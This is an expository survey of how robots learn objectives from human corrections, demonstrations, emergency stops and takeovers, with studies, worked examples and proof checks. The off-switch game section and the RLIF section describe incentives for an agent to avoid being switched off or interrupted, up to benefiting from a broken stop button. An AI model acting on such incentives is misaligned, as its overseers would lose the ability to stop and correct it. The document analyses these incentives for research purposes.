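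Losey and colleagues ran two user studies with a seven-joint JACO2 arm. The first was the ten-person study behind the opening example, in which the arm tilted a cup, carried it too high or took it over a laptop, depending on the task. The researchers chose the intended objective, showed participants the robot's initial path and the desired one, and asked them to get the desired behaviour with as little interaction as possible. Each participant attempted each task twice with the learning robot and twice with a robot that used impedance control and did not learn.

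People pushed the learning robot with less force and for less time, and its behaviour was closer to what they had been asked to achieve (p < 0.0001 for each). They also rated it on scales from 1 to 7, where higher is better.

| What participants rated | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| The robot understood what they wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| It needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
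| It worked with them | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| It was easy to anticipate its response | 4.90 | 4.70 |

The first three differences were significant and the last was not. One participant said that, after a hard enough push, the robot "would seem to fall into another mode" and then do things correctly. People could see the robot had changed, but they did not find it easier to predict.

The result is strong, but the baseline was weak, because a robot that forgets every push will do worse than almost any robot that learns from them. Losey and colleagues also compared learning with deformation alone, but only in simulation. The learning robot avoided a laptop on its own after four corrections, while the deforming robot needed more pushes and more effort from the simulated person. In the user study, the robot's objective for each task contained only path length and the one feature that needed correcting,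 so the robot had no opportunity to change another feature by mistake.

In the second study, twelve people, eleven of them with a technical background, corrected an arm whose objective included path length, the cup's angle and its distance from the table. In one task, only the weight on distance from the table was wrong. In the other, the weight on the cup's angle was wrong too. Each participant used two update rules, one that updated a single feature at a time and one that updated all of them at once. The results table compares the two rules.

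| Measure | One weight wrong | Two weights wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of the final weights with the intended ones | No significant difference | Better |
| Final error in the cup's angle | Smaller | Smaller |
| Final error in the distance from the table | Larger | Smaller |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer | Fewer |
| Time and force spent on pushing | No significant difference | No significant difference |

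The restriction helped when there was more to teach. When only the distance from the table was wrong, it protected the cup weight, which was already correct, but the robot learned the table weight less accurately (p < 0.001). This may be because the robot updated only the cup weight when a push tilted the cup more than it lowered it.

Participants thought the one-at-a-time robot interpreted their corrections better (p = 0.031) and that they had to undo less (p < 0.01), but they did not feel significantly more successful at teaching it. They also knew which rule the robot was using and how it worked, which someone at home probably would not, and some may have adapted their pushes accordingly.

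Both studies used two or three easily understood features, and the robot already had a feature for whatever the participants were supposed to care about. Bobu and colleagues do not assume that the robot has such a feature.

### Learning from slight improvements

The update rule is older than its use with pushes. Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, applied it to robot arms in an approach called coactive learning. The robot proposes a trajectory, the user returns a slightly better one, and the robot changes its weights by the difference in features between the two. Users never have to show the best trajectory, which is hard with an arm that has many joints.

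Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, prove that slight improvements are enough. Suppose that each improvement closes, on average, at least a fraction q of the gap between the robot's trajectory and the best one, as scored by the user's intended objective. After T rounds, the robot's average regret is then at most

2 · C · ‖w*‖ / (q · √T)

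where w* stands for the intended weights and C limits the size of the features. A user who closes half the gap each time may need four times as many rounds to reach the same guarantee as one who always shows the best trajectory. A further term, left out here, allows for rounds in which the feedback is worse than assumed.

The proof depends on comparing the user's version with the robot's own plan. The robot chose that plan because it scored highest under its current weights, so the user's version cannot score higher under those weights. The update therefore never pushes the weights further in the direction they already point, and their length grows no faster than √T. But if the user kept making large improvements by the intended objective, the weights would grow towards w* in proportion to T. The √T limit rules this out, so the improvements must become smaller, which means the robot's proposals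 are getting better.

This guarantee covers only behaviour on the tasks that come up. The learned weights may not be close to the intended ones, and a robot could meet the guarantee with an objective that would make it perform badly on some task it has never encountered.

Jain and colleagues tested the approach on 35 household tasks and 16 grocery checkout tasks, using 3,400 trajectories that experts had rated from 1 to 5. Over 20 rounds of feedback, the rating of the robot's first choice averaged 89% of the best available rating at the checkout and 85% in the household, compared with 57% and 44% for a planner with hand-written preferences.

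For comparison, a method that treated each improved trajectory as an optimal demonstration reached only 45% and 54%, because it accumulated examples that contradicted one another. A trajectory that only improves on a bad plan misleads a learner that treats it as the best possible one. The two methods also used different learning algorithms, so the interpretation of the feedback may not explain the whole gap.

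Five people also trained a real checkout robot on ten tasks each. They could pick a better trajectory from a list or take hold of the arm and move one point of the path. On average, they needed about five pieces of feedback and 5.5 minutes per task. The robot learned between proposals, whereas the robot that Losey and colleagues built applies nearly the same rule during a single motion.

### Keeping track of uncertainty

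The rules so far produce a single best estimate of the weights and don't indicate how far to trust it. Suppose a user pushes a robot's arm away from a laptop, and a table happens to be on the same side. The robot learns to avoid both, although the user may not mind it crossing the table. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) aims to make the robot represent its uncertainty about the table. It replaces the fixed step size with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating something from noisy measurements. The filter keeps a variance for each weight and takes larger steps where the variance is larger.

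Suppose that raising either the height weight or the laptop weight by 1 would lower the corresponding feature in the robot's best plan by 0.5, and that the noise in people's corrections has a variance of 0.25. The robot's estimate of the height weight has a variance of 1, while its estimate of the laptop weight has a variance of only 0.01. If a push lowers both features by 0.3, the filter raises the height weight by 0.3 and the laptop weight by 0.006. The filter therefore offers some protection against unintended learning, but only for weights that the robot has already estimated precisely.

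The filter also accounts for whether a push could have been informative. If the laptop is far from the robot's path, small pushes do not change the overlap, and the robot learns nothing about the laptop. A robot that can choose its starting position, or practise in a virtual scene, can therefore look for places where the features it is least sure about matter. After training, it can plan cautiously around whatever remains uncertain.

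Losey and O'Malley tested this only on simulated users. Each time, the user moved the worst point of the path towards where they wanted it. The filter learned faster than the method with a fixed step size, and faster still when the robot chose among 48 layouts.

How much the filter's variance shrinks depends on the layout and the current estimate, but not on what the person then does. The robot can therefore choose informative layouts in advance, but a push that contradicts its current estimate shrinks the variance just as much as one that confirms it. Under the exact Bayesian update, a surprising push can leave the robot less certain than before, as the downward push did in the example with two paths.

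### Reading several pushes together

The update rule treats every push as a separate event, which can lead the robot to infer the wrong objective. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes two robot arms carrying a full grocery bag towards the wrong place on a table. A person can push only one arm at a time, so the first push squeezes or stretches the bag, and the second push, on the other arm, restores its shape. If the robot interprets the first push on its own, it concludes that the bag's shape is unimportant.

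Their method scores the whole sequence of pushes. For each candidate objective, it adds up the rewards of all the intermediate trajectories, with more weight on later ones, and subtracts the effort of pushing. It then compares the result with the best score possible for that objective with the same number of pushes. Even someone who cares about the bag has to deform it briefly, so the first push no longer counts heavily against that objective. Finding the best sequence is slow, but the robot can do it before the task begins.

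Nine people corrected the two arms in five rounds each. The robot had to identify the intended objective from three candidates.

| How the robot interpreted the pushes | Correct objective identified |
|---|---|
| Each push separately | 31% |
| Only the initial and final trajectories | 53% |
| The whole sequence | 82% |

The test had only three candidates, which made it much easier than finding weights from scratch. Guessing would have been right a third of the time, and treating the pushes separately did no better. In an online simulation with 15 participants, comparing only the initial and final trajectories worked about as well as using the sequence of corrections when there was one robot, but much worse when there were two. Interpreting pushes together seems to matter most when people can't fix everything at once.

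### What later work does with the comparison

*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) still compares the corrected motion with the plan, but does not require the objective to be a weighted sum of features. It uses 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. Each correction becomes a comparison between the person's trajectory and the part of the plan that the robot had not yet carried out. From these comparisons, a small neural network, or alternatively a linear function, learns to assign higher values to the corrected behaviour.

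The test was to infer the task's goal from a correction. Error was measured as the divergence from a distribution centred on the true goal.

| What the learner compared | Linear function | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of each whole trajectory | 1.70 | 0.70 |
| Values at 30 matching points along the two trajectories | 1.57 | 0.07 |

The network did better in both cases, and by far the best result came from comparing the trajectories point by point. This is a little surprising, because the comparison assumes that every point of the correction is better than its counterpart in the plan, and people may have to pass through a worse position to reach a better one. The features included how directly and legibly the arm moved towards a possible goal, so the advantage may not carry over to features such as heights and distances. Training also used the true goals, and Wang and Fitzgerald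 did not use the learned values to control a robot. Learning from when people stepped in, as well as how they corrected the robot, helped most with predicting when they would intervene.

*When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) gives corrections a smaller role. They determine the directions in which a robot may adjust its actions, and the robot then finds the right adjustment by trial and error, using a reward from the task itself. It never treats the person's corrected motion as a target to copy. This makes sense when the robot can measure its own success, for example by checking whether a part is in place. It doesn't suit a preference such as how high someone wants a cup carried, because the robot has no reward to learn from until it infers one from the person.

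## Why corrections can rule out objectives that demonstrations allow

A demonstration shows only that one trajectory is at least as good as all the others. A correction gives the agent two trajectories to compare, neither of which has to be the best, so it can reveal how imperfect trajectories rank against each other. Corrections also tend to come when the agent is in a situation that a demonstrator would have avoided. Both advantages depend on certain conditions.

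### Ranking imperfect trajectories

Suppose a task has two features and three possible trajectories, and the intended weights are (1, 1).

| Trajectory | Features | Reward under the intended weights (1, 1) | Reward under the weights (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 2) | 4 | 2 |
| B | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| C | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Rescaling the weights doesn't change the objective, so we can describe an objective by the direction of its weight vector, measured as an angle from the axis of the first feature. The intended weights are at 45 degrees, and the weights (0, 1) are at 90. Before any feedback, all 360 degrees are possible.

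If the owner demonstrates A, the agent learns that A is at least as good as B, which requires w₂ ≥ 0, and at least as good as C, which requires 2w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0. Together these leave the directions from 0 to 116.6 degrees. The agent has learned nothing about whether B is better than C.

Suppose the agent attempts C and the owner corrects it to B. The difference in features is (2, −1), so 2w₁ − w₂ ≥ 0, and the range shrinks to between 0 and 63.4 degrees. The correction excludes the weights (0, 1), which fitted the demonstration. An agent with those weights does what its owner wants as long as A is available. If an obstacle blocks A, it chooses C over B, and no number of perfect demonstrations of A would have revealed the problem.

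Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, adapt the same argument from earlier work and illustrate it with three actions. Their agent learns a reward of 1 for the best outcome and 0 for the other two, although one of those is far worse than the other. It acts correctly until the environment changes and the best action no longer leads to the best outcome. They propose ranking demonstrations as a fix, and a correction provides part of such a ranking.

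The benefit depends on which two trajectories the correction connects. If the owner corrects C straight to A, the agent infers 2w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0, which it already knew from the demonstration. Correcting B to A is also redundant. In general, a correction that ends at the demonstrated trajectory adds nothing if the situation is the same and the demonstrator was reliable.

The person's reason for stopping at B therefore matters. A may be unavailable, or the person may only want to make a quick improvement. In the second case, the agent must compare B with C alone. Suppose A was within reach, and the agent instead assumed, as Jeon and colleagues do for pushes, that the person had picked the best correction within reach. The agent would then conclude that B is at least as good as A. Combined with the demonstration, this would force the second weight to zero and exclude the intended objective.

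A demonstration can provide the same information if the owner blocks A first and then demonstrates B. But the owner has to think of that situation in advance, whereas if the agent attempts C, the owner can correct it without having anticipated the situation.

Imperfect demonstrators also reveal something about the ranking through their mistakes. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, someone with the intended weights would demonstrate C by mistake 4% of the time, compared with 24% for someone with the weights (0, 1). The agent can learn from the absence of C, but slowly. Just over four demonstrations of A favour the intended weights over (0, 1) as strongly as one correction from C to B.

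### From one correction to a full ranking

Skalse and colleagues order sources of feedback by how ambiguous they are, which makes the argument more general. One source is no more ambiguous than a second if unlimited data from the first would distinguish every pair of reward functions that unlimited data from the second would. This holds whenever we could calculate the second source's data from the first's. A complete ranking of the trajectories determines which one is best, so it is never more ambiguous than a perfect demonstration. Brown and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the volume of the feasible set when rewards are linear.

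A single correction gives much less information than a complete ranking. The correction from C to B alone leaves a 180-degree range of possible objectives, including some under which A is the worst of the three trajectories. The demonstration and this correction each rule out objectives that the other allows.

Brown and colleagues also argue that each random comparison halves the number of wrong objectives, so that seven would remove 99% of them. This is too optimistic because they assume that all wrong objectives are equally easy to eliminate. An objective close to the intended one agrees with it on most comparisons, so few comparisons rule it out. With two features and comparisons in uniformly random directions, k comparisons leave on average 360/(k + 1) of the original 360 degrees of possible objectives. Seven comparisons leave 45 degrees, or an eighth of the range, and removing 99% takes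 99 comparisons.

Corrections are more informative when they change the agent's own plans rather than random ones. The agent's plan scores highest under its learned weights, so a correction to any lower-scoring plan rules out those weights. With two features, if the agent always plans using the middle of the remaining range of possible weights, each such correction eliminates at least half of that range. This continues only while the agent makes plans that someone corrects.

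### Learning in the states the agent reaches

Demonstrations cover the situations that demonstrators get into, which may not be the ones the agent gets into. The standard analysis of this problem comes from imitation learning, in which an agent copies actions without inferring an objective. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from an agent that has learned from demonstrations and picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states the expert visits. One mistake can take it somewhere the expert never went, where it is more likely to make another. If each step costs at most 1, the worst-case result over T steps is

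cost of the agent ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε

For example, suppose that ε is 0.001 and the agent never recovers from a mistake. On average, it spends 4.9 steps off course in a 100-step task and 18.8 in a 200-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of steps off course. If mistakes did not compound, the averages would be only 0.1 and 0.2.

Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The agent first trains on an expert's demonstrations of the task. Then the agent acts, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. The agent adds these labels to its data, retrains on all of it and repeats the process. After several rounds, the version that performs best in validation becomes the final agent.

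The benefit depends on how recoverable mistakes are. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the agent errs with probability ε in the states that it visits itself, then

cost of the agent ≤ cost of the expert + uTε

In the 100-step task, the earlier bound allows an extra cost of 10. If the expert needs at most five steps to undo any mistake, u is about 5 and the new bound allows only 0.5. If a mistake cannot be undone, such as dropping the cup, u may be close to T, in which case the improvement disappears.

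With enough data in each round, DAgger comes within a constant of this bound after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. But ε is now the error of the best single policy (a rule for choosing actions) on all the states collected during training. This may be larger than the error on the expert's states alone, because the agent also has to learn what to do after its own mistakes.

Ross and colleagues tested this on a racing game in which the kart can fall off the track. A person provided the steering. Training on more of the person's laps did not help, because the laps were all similar and none showed how to recover. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off altogether after 15 rounds of about one lap each. In a version of Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. An agent trained only on its demonstrations often got stuck up against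 obstacles, a position the program had never been in. DAgger's agents got stuck there in early rounds and learned from the program's labels how to get out.

This procedure is harder for people than for planning programs. According to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), constant switching between the agent's actions and the expert's makes it hard for experts to correct the agent. In a variant called HG-DAgger, the expert decides when to take over and when to hand back control. This is closer to the corrections discussed so far, but the expert labels only some of the states the agent reaches, and the guarantee for DAgger assumes a label for every one.

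### When demonstrations are enough

Later work has weakened the case against demonstrations. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show that the quadratic growth comes partly from how the agent trains and how we count its mistakes. They consider the probability that the agent departs from the expert anywhere in a trajectory. If the expert is deterministic, the two visit the same states until the first departure, so this probability is the same whichever one chooses the actions. An agent can keep it small by training with log loss, a standard method that makes the expert's recorded actions as probable as possible.

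For a deterministic expert, the performance gap between the agent and the expert then grows only in proportion to T. Foster and colleagues also prove that feedback on the states the agent itself visits cannot improve on this in general. Their result assumes that the agent can represent the expert's behaviour exactly and uses the same parameters at every step.

They also construct cases where such feedback does help. In one, the expert's first move follows a complicated random pattern, but the second move can easily make up for a bad first one. An agent with only demonstrations has to learn the complicated pattern, while one that gets feedback on its own attempts can do badly on the first move and learn to repair the damage. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) make a related point in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*. An agent that cannot copy the expert everywhere has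 to make some mistakes, and it needs to interact with the environment to find out which of them are costly.

Robots are a harder case because their actions are continuous, so an agent cannot expect to match the expert exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the resulting errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system where disturbances die out by themselves. The result applies to agents whose actions are a smooth, deterministic function of the current state, including those trained by inverse reinforcement learning without further interaction. In their example, committing to several actions at a time or using sufficiently varied demonstrations can avoid the problem.

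It is less clear how often robots run into this worst case. Foster and colleagues trained a simulated walker with continuous actions and found that its performance did not get worse as the task got longer.

Mistakes by the expert strengthen the case for feedback on the agent's own behaviour. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) study how an agent can learn from an expert who sometimes takes a wrong action. The agent should learn to act as the expert would without these errors. They prove that the number of demonstrations needed can grow exponentially with the length of the task. If 5% of actions are wrong, for example, only about 1 in 170 demonstrations of 100 steps has no errors. If the expert instead labels states that the agent reaches, the number of rounds needed grows at most with the square of the length. A wrong label does not send the agent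 off course, because the agent chooses its own actions. The main results assume that the agent knows how often and in what way the expert errs. In tests with language models on arithmetic and word problems, labels on the models' own attempts worked considerably better than demonstrations when the expert made mistakes.

The discussion so far concerns agents that copy actions. An agent that plans from a learned objective doesn't need to have seen a recovery, because it can work one out if its objective is right. But demonstrations barely constrain the reward in states that an optimal demonstrator never enters. A correction at the edge of the racetrack compares two ways of continuing from there, and laps down the middle may never provide that comparison. How much the correction adds depends on the form of the reward function. If the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, the same weights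 apply everywhere, and the laps may already have determined them. If it is a flexible neural network, good laps may reveal little about what the person wants at the edge.

### Feasible sets under limited and unlimited feedback

Larian and colleagues measured how much each kind of feedback narrows the feasible set in a small gridworld with two features, white cells and grey cells. Each feature has one weight, so the feasible set is a wedge of a disc. They drew feedback at random, computed the share of the disc that remained, and averaged over 100 repetitions.

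With five pieces of each kind of feedback, demonstrations left the smallest wedge, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. The order was the same throughout the tested range of 1 to 20 pieces. Even one demonstration left only a thin wedge, because it compares the best action with every alternative in each state along the way, while a piece of any other kind gives a single inequality. By 15 or 20 pieces, comparisons left a wedge almost as small as demonstrations did, but corrections and stops still left much larger ones. Comparing equal numbers of pieces favours demonstrations, since guiding a robot through a whole task usually takes more effort than giving it a push.

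With unlimited feedback, the order changed. Comparisons left the smallest set, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops. The example with A, B and C shows how such a reversal can happen.

| Feedback from a perfectly reliable person | Directions left |
|---|---|
| Any number of demonstrations of A | 116.6 degrees |
| One correction | 180 degrees |
| Two different corrections | 63.4 to 126.9 degrees (average 102.3) |
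| All three corrections | 63.4 degrees |

Corrections probably make slow progress because random corrections take a long time to include the few that separate the intended objective from its close neighbours, as in the calculation with random comparisons. Larian and colleagues attribute the slow progress to both trajectories starting in the same state, so that repeated corrections soon stop adding information. This cannot be the whole explanation, because unlimited corrections have the same restriction and still left a smaller set of possible objectives than demonstrations did.

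### Checking the propositions

Larian and colleagues also prove three propositions about unlimited feedback. Together, these show that the feasible set left by comparisons lies strictly inside each of the sets left by demonstrations, corrections, and emergency stops, and has a smaller volume. Each proof shows that comparisons provide every inequality that the other kind of feedback provides, plus at least one more that narrows the feasible set further.

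The inclusion step is sound in spirit but needs some repairs:

- **Ties.** Suppose two optimal trajectories have features (2, 0) and (0, 2). Someone who demonstrates both reveals that the two weights are equal. The paper's comparisons cover only pairs in which one trajectory is strictly better, so they miss this, and the proposition about demonstrations fails. It holds again if people can answer that two trajectories are equally good.
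- **A missing condition.** The formulas for corrections and stops leave out the requirement that the preferred trajectory really be better under the intended objective. As printed, the formula for corrections includes every pair in both orders, which would make all trajectories from the same start equally good. The surrounding text makes the intended meaning clear.
- **Standing still.** A stop compares continuing with standing still from that moment on. Comparisons can reproduce this only if standing still is among the trajectories that people can compare, which is not true in every environment.

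The other step, that the inclusion is strict, depends on an assumption that appears only in the appendix. The assumption is that some comparison excludes a positive-volume part of the other feasible set, which is close to assuming the conclusion. This is reasonable for most environments that aren't very small, but it can fail. If there are only two trajectories, a demonstration and a comparison provide the same inequality. If every trajectory starts in the same state, as A, B and C do, unlimited corrections are exactly as informative as unlimited comparisons.

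Larian and colleagues add a lemma about emergency stops. The stopped motion and the full motion are identical up to the stop, so they differ only in features that occur along that trajectory. If an arm never goes near a laptop, stopping it reveals nothing about the laptop feature's weight. The lemma is correct, but it considers one trajectory at a time, and stops on other trajectories may involve the missing features. In the gridworld, any path that crosses both white and grey cells involves both features, so the lemma does not limit what stops on that path could reveal. The proposition about stops therefore also depends on the appendix's assumption, and the wide wedge in the experiment must have some other cause.

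None of the propositions compares corrections with demonstrations directly. In the paper, that part of the order rests on a computed figure for one gridworld with two features, but a short argument also supports it. Each inequality from a demonstration compares an optimal trajectory with another one from the same start, and a correction from the other trajectory to the optimal one gives the same inequality. If people corrected every trajectory into every better one, the agent would learn everything demonstrations could teach it (ties aside) and usually more.

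No such argument shows that demonstrations rule out every objective that stops do. A stop can rank two imperfect trajectories, as the correction from C to B does, so it may exclude an objective that demonstrations allow, even if stops leave more objectives possible overall.

Unlimited corrections are also a stronger idealisation than unlimited demonstrations, because the agent must try every trajectory, including those its learned objective ranks low. After the demonstration of A, an agent whose weights lie between 0 and 63.4 degrees would never attempt C, even with A blocked. Nobody would then correct it from C to B, so its feasible set would still extend to 116.6 degrees.

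Finally, the analysis assumes that the human never makes a mistake. If the owner once moved the agent from B to C by accident, the agent would keep the directions from 63.4 to 116.6 degrees and discard the intended weights at 45 degrees.

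## Models of stopping, taking over and letting the agent continue

A push on a robot arm is both an intervention and a correction, and models of physical corrections mostly learn from the correction. Pressing a stop button is only an intervention, because it ends the motion and changes nothing else.

### What a stop implies

Jeon and colleagues treat a stop as a choice between the planned trajectory and one that follows the motion so far and then stands still. Every earlier trajectory in the cup example reached the far side of the table, so the reward for arriving made no difference. A halted arm never arrives, so arrival now needs a value, say 12. Suppose the owner presses stop after three steps, just before the cup reaches the laptop.

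| Trajectory | Height | Laptop | Length | Arrives | Reward under the owner's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, straight across (the plan) | 6 | 4 | 10 | Yes | −12 |
| The plan, stopped after three steps | 6 | 0 | 3 | No | −9 |
| Low, straight across | 2 | 4 | 10 | Yes | −8 |
| Low, around the laptop | 2 | 0 | 13 | Yes | −3 |

If the agent knows the length weight and the value of arriving, it can infer from the stop that the laptop weight is at most −1.25. It learns nothing about the height weight, because the stopped cup stays at the height where the plan would have carried it. It also can't tell that the owner would have liked the low detour much better than either option. In the gridworld that Larian and colleagues studied, emergency stops narrowed the feasible set less than any other kind of feedback.

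Letting the arm continue is just as ambiguous. The high path around the laptop would give the owner a reward of −7, which is more than they would get by stopping the arm after three steps. The owner would therefore let it run, even though the low detour would be better by 4.

### The off-switch game

The choice between stopping and doing nothing comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which examines when a robot has a reason to leave its off switch working. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a human decide whether to stop it.

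Suppose the robot estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the human knows what the plan is worth and stops it only when it is bad, waiting for the human's decision has an expected value of 6. The robot therefore prefers to leave its off switch enabled.

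This preference depends on the robot being uncertain and the human being fairly reliable. A robot that knows what its plan is worth gains nothing by asking. If the human makes the wrong decision 40% of the time, waiting is worth only 2, the same as acting immediately. Someone who presses the switch at random provides no information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car with a toddler as its only passenger, which should not offer the child an off switch. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) adds that a robot with information the human lacks may sometimes do best to avoid being switched off, even if the human is perfectly rational and the robot is trying to help.

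### A standard of good enough

A person who can take over can do more than stop the robot. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the person considers some actions in some states good enough. The person leaves the robot alone while it keeps to these, even if they would have acted differently. As soon as it does anything else, they take over and bring it back to good enough states and actions.

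The robot learns a cost Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s and always picks the action with the lowest cost. Each recording constrains this cost in three ways.

| Part of the recording | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Robot in control, well before a takeover | Q(s, a) ≤ B |
| Robot in control, just before a takeover | Q(s, a) > B |
| Person in control | Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every other action a′ |

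B is an arbitrary threshold, which the researchers set to zero. The first two constraints come from the timing of the takeover, and the third comes from the correction that follows. During training, each violation adds a penalty that grows with its size. Under the published penalties, a cost of B everywhere would satisfy all the constraints, much as a reward of zero fits any demonstration. A learner therefore needs a margin or a sensible starting point.

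Someone also has to decide how much of the robot's driving before a takeover counts as bad. Spencer and colleagues tested the method on a small model car and chose the last 15 steps, about three metres, because the car planned that far ahead. They measured how many samples the car needed before it could reliably turn right without colliding, and how jerkily it steered after training.

| What the car learned from | Samples from the expert | All samples | Jerkiness |
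|---|---|---|---|
| Full demonstrations | Over 1,680 | Over 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| Corrections only (HG-DAgger) | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| Corrections and their timing | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |

The human driver's jerkiness was 0.0114. The car that learned only from corrections avoided collisions sooner, but it had mainly seen abrupt recoveries and wove as if it were always recovering. The other car used the timing of takeovers as evidence that its smooth driving between them was acceptable. In simulation, using the timing also reduced the number of samples needed. Spencer and colleagues prove that a robot can in principle learn to stay within the acceptable region from stops alone. A robot that learns only from corrections may become good at recovering but still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding situations that require recovery.

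The expert's strictness also mattered in simulation. An expert who took over at the slightest fault did most of the driving and kept the car from reaching informative states, while a very lenient one gave it too little feedback.

### Interventions as negative rewards

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses the intervention directly as a reward. The step just before an intervention gets a reward of −1 and every other step gets 0. The agent then uses reinforcement learning, which improves behaviour by trial and error, to maximise the discounted total. With a discount factor of 0.9, an intervention ten steps away lowers that total by 0.35, so the agent has a reason to avoid situations that lead to one. The paper gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that avoids interventions learns not to get that close, instead of learning to brake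 hard as it would by copying the driver.

The method doesn't need a skilled expert, only one who can recognise bad behaviour. In most of the simulations, the expert intervenes according to

P(intervene | s) = p if Q(s, expert's action) > Q(s, agent's action) + δ, and 1 − p otherwise

Here Q is the total future reward the expert predicts for an action, so higher is better. δ is how much worse the agent's action may be before the expert objects, and p is close to 1, for example 0.95. The expert can judge actions using a good Q and still act badly. The table shows results with the weakest experts, scaled so that a reference expert scores 100.

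| Task | Expert's own score | RLIF, interventions by the formula | RLIF, interventions at random | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen with a robot hand | About 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking on two legs | About 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping on one leg | About 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

The agents did far better than the experts who supervised them, and the difference between the two RLIF columns shows how much the timing contributed. On the hopping task, random interventions still led to a score of 75, though with large variation, so something other than timing must also have helped. With a real person intervening, a robot arm learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres and to unfold a cloth. It inserted the peg every time after six rounds and 20 minutes, and unfolded the cloth with 95% success after seven rounds.

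Avoiding interventions is not always enough to do the task. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) trained a simulated spacecraft to land under a supervisor who stopped it only when it descended too fast near the ground. With RLIF, it learned to stay away from the ground. They measure how informative a supervisor is by comparing the intended reward of the best and worst policies among those that lead to the fewest interventions. A supervisor who objects to every action except the best one leaves only the best policy in this set, while one who objects to a single bad action leaves many, including some that never complete the task.

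Their alternative, RIFT, also penalises the agent for departing from the policy it had before the interventions. That policy already contained some knowledge of how to land, and the spacecraft landed with RIFT. RIFT also worked better when interventions came late, which makes it harder to tell which action caused them. But when the earlier policy had learned only from interventions, RIFT barely changed that policy's success rate of nearly 50%. All the supervisors in these tests were simulated.

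RLIF also gives the agent a different incentive from the robot's in the off-switch game. That robot benefits from having the switch because a press gives it information about what the human wants. An agent with RLIF's reward learns to avoid being interrupted, so it would gain from anything that prevented interventions, including a broken stop button. This probably made no difference in the experiments, where the agents had no obvious way to interfere with their supervisors.

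### Predicting when a person will step in

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, start from the fact that people usually have to decide before they see what a robot does next. They therefore compare their own action with what they expect from the robot:

P(intervene | s) = sum over a of π(a | s) · F(Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c)

In this formula, π(a | s) is the probability, under the Boltzmann model, that the person would choose action a. E[Q(s, a′)] is the average value of the actions a′ the person expects from the robot. The number c represents the effort of intervening, and F is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero.

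Korkmaz and Bıyık illustrate the idea with a robot that moves quickly towards a jar at the edge of a counter. Suppose that steering away has a value of 0, hitting a glass jar −5 and hitting a plastic one −1, and that c = 2. A person who would steer away, and who expects a collision, intervenes with probability 0.999 for the glass jar and 0.16 for the plastic one. If the person wrongly believes the robot will steer away, the probability is only 0.02, even for glass. A person who doesn't intervene may therefore be approving of what they wrongly expect the robot to do.

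The robot doesn't know Q, but under the Boltzmann model the difference in value between two actions equals the difference in their log probabilities, so the robot doesn't need a reward function. It trains one neural network to represent the person's policy, which it then uses as its own, and another to represent what the person expects it to do. Training adjusts both networks so that the formula predicts when the person intervenes, and also adjusts the first to imitate what the person does after taking over.

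In four simulated tasks with 15 episodes or fewer, MILE matched or beat five other methods given the same number of interventions. But the simulated people intervened according to MILE's own formula, which favoured it. In a test with a real person, a robot arm had to put an octagonal block through a matching hole. Its initial policy, trained on 120 demonstrations, could not complete the task. After four rounds of three trajectories each, MILE succeeded 80% of the time, while the other methods hardly improved.

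Korkmaz and Bıyık then asked ten people to supervise the same arm, to check whether the formula describes real interventions. Each participant watched three of the robot's attempts, then supervised five trajectories in a single round and, in a second experiment, five rounds of two trajectories each. Participants intervened around 30–40% of the time, so always predicting "no intervention" would have been right 60–70% of the time. MILE predicted interventions better than this rule and a neural network trained on the earlier rounds. Most participants rated MILE's effectiveness and speed of adaptation as adequate.

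The model assumes that people predict the robot's behavior accurately, and it uses only the current state. Using only the current state may fit real takeovers poorly, since *Q-OIL* (2026) found that they tend to follow stalled or falling progress rather than a single bad action.

### What silence is worth

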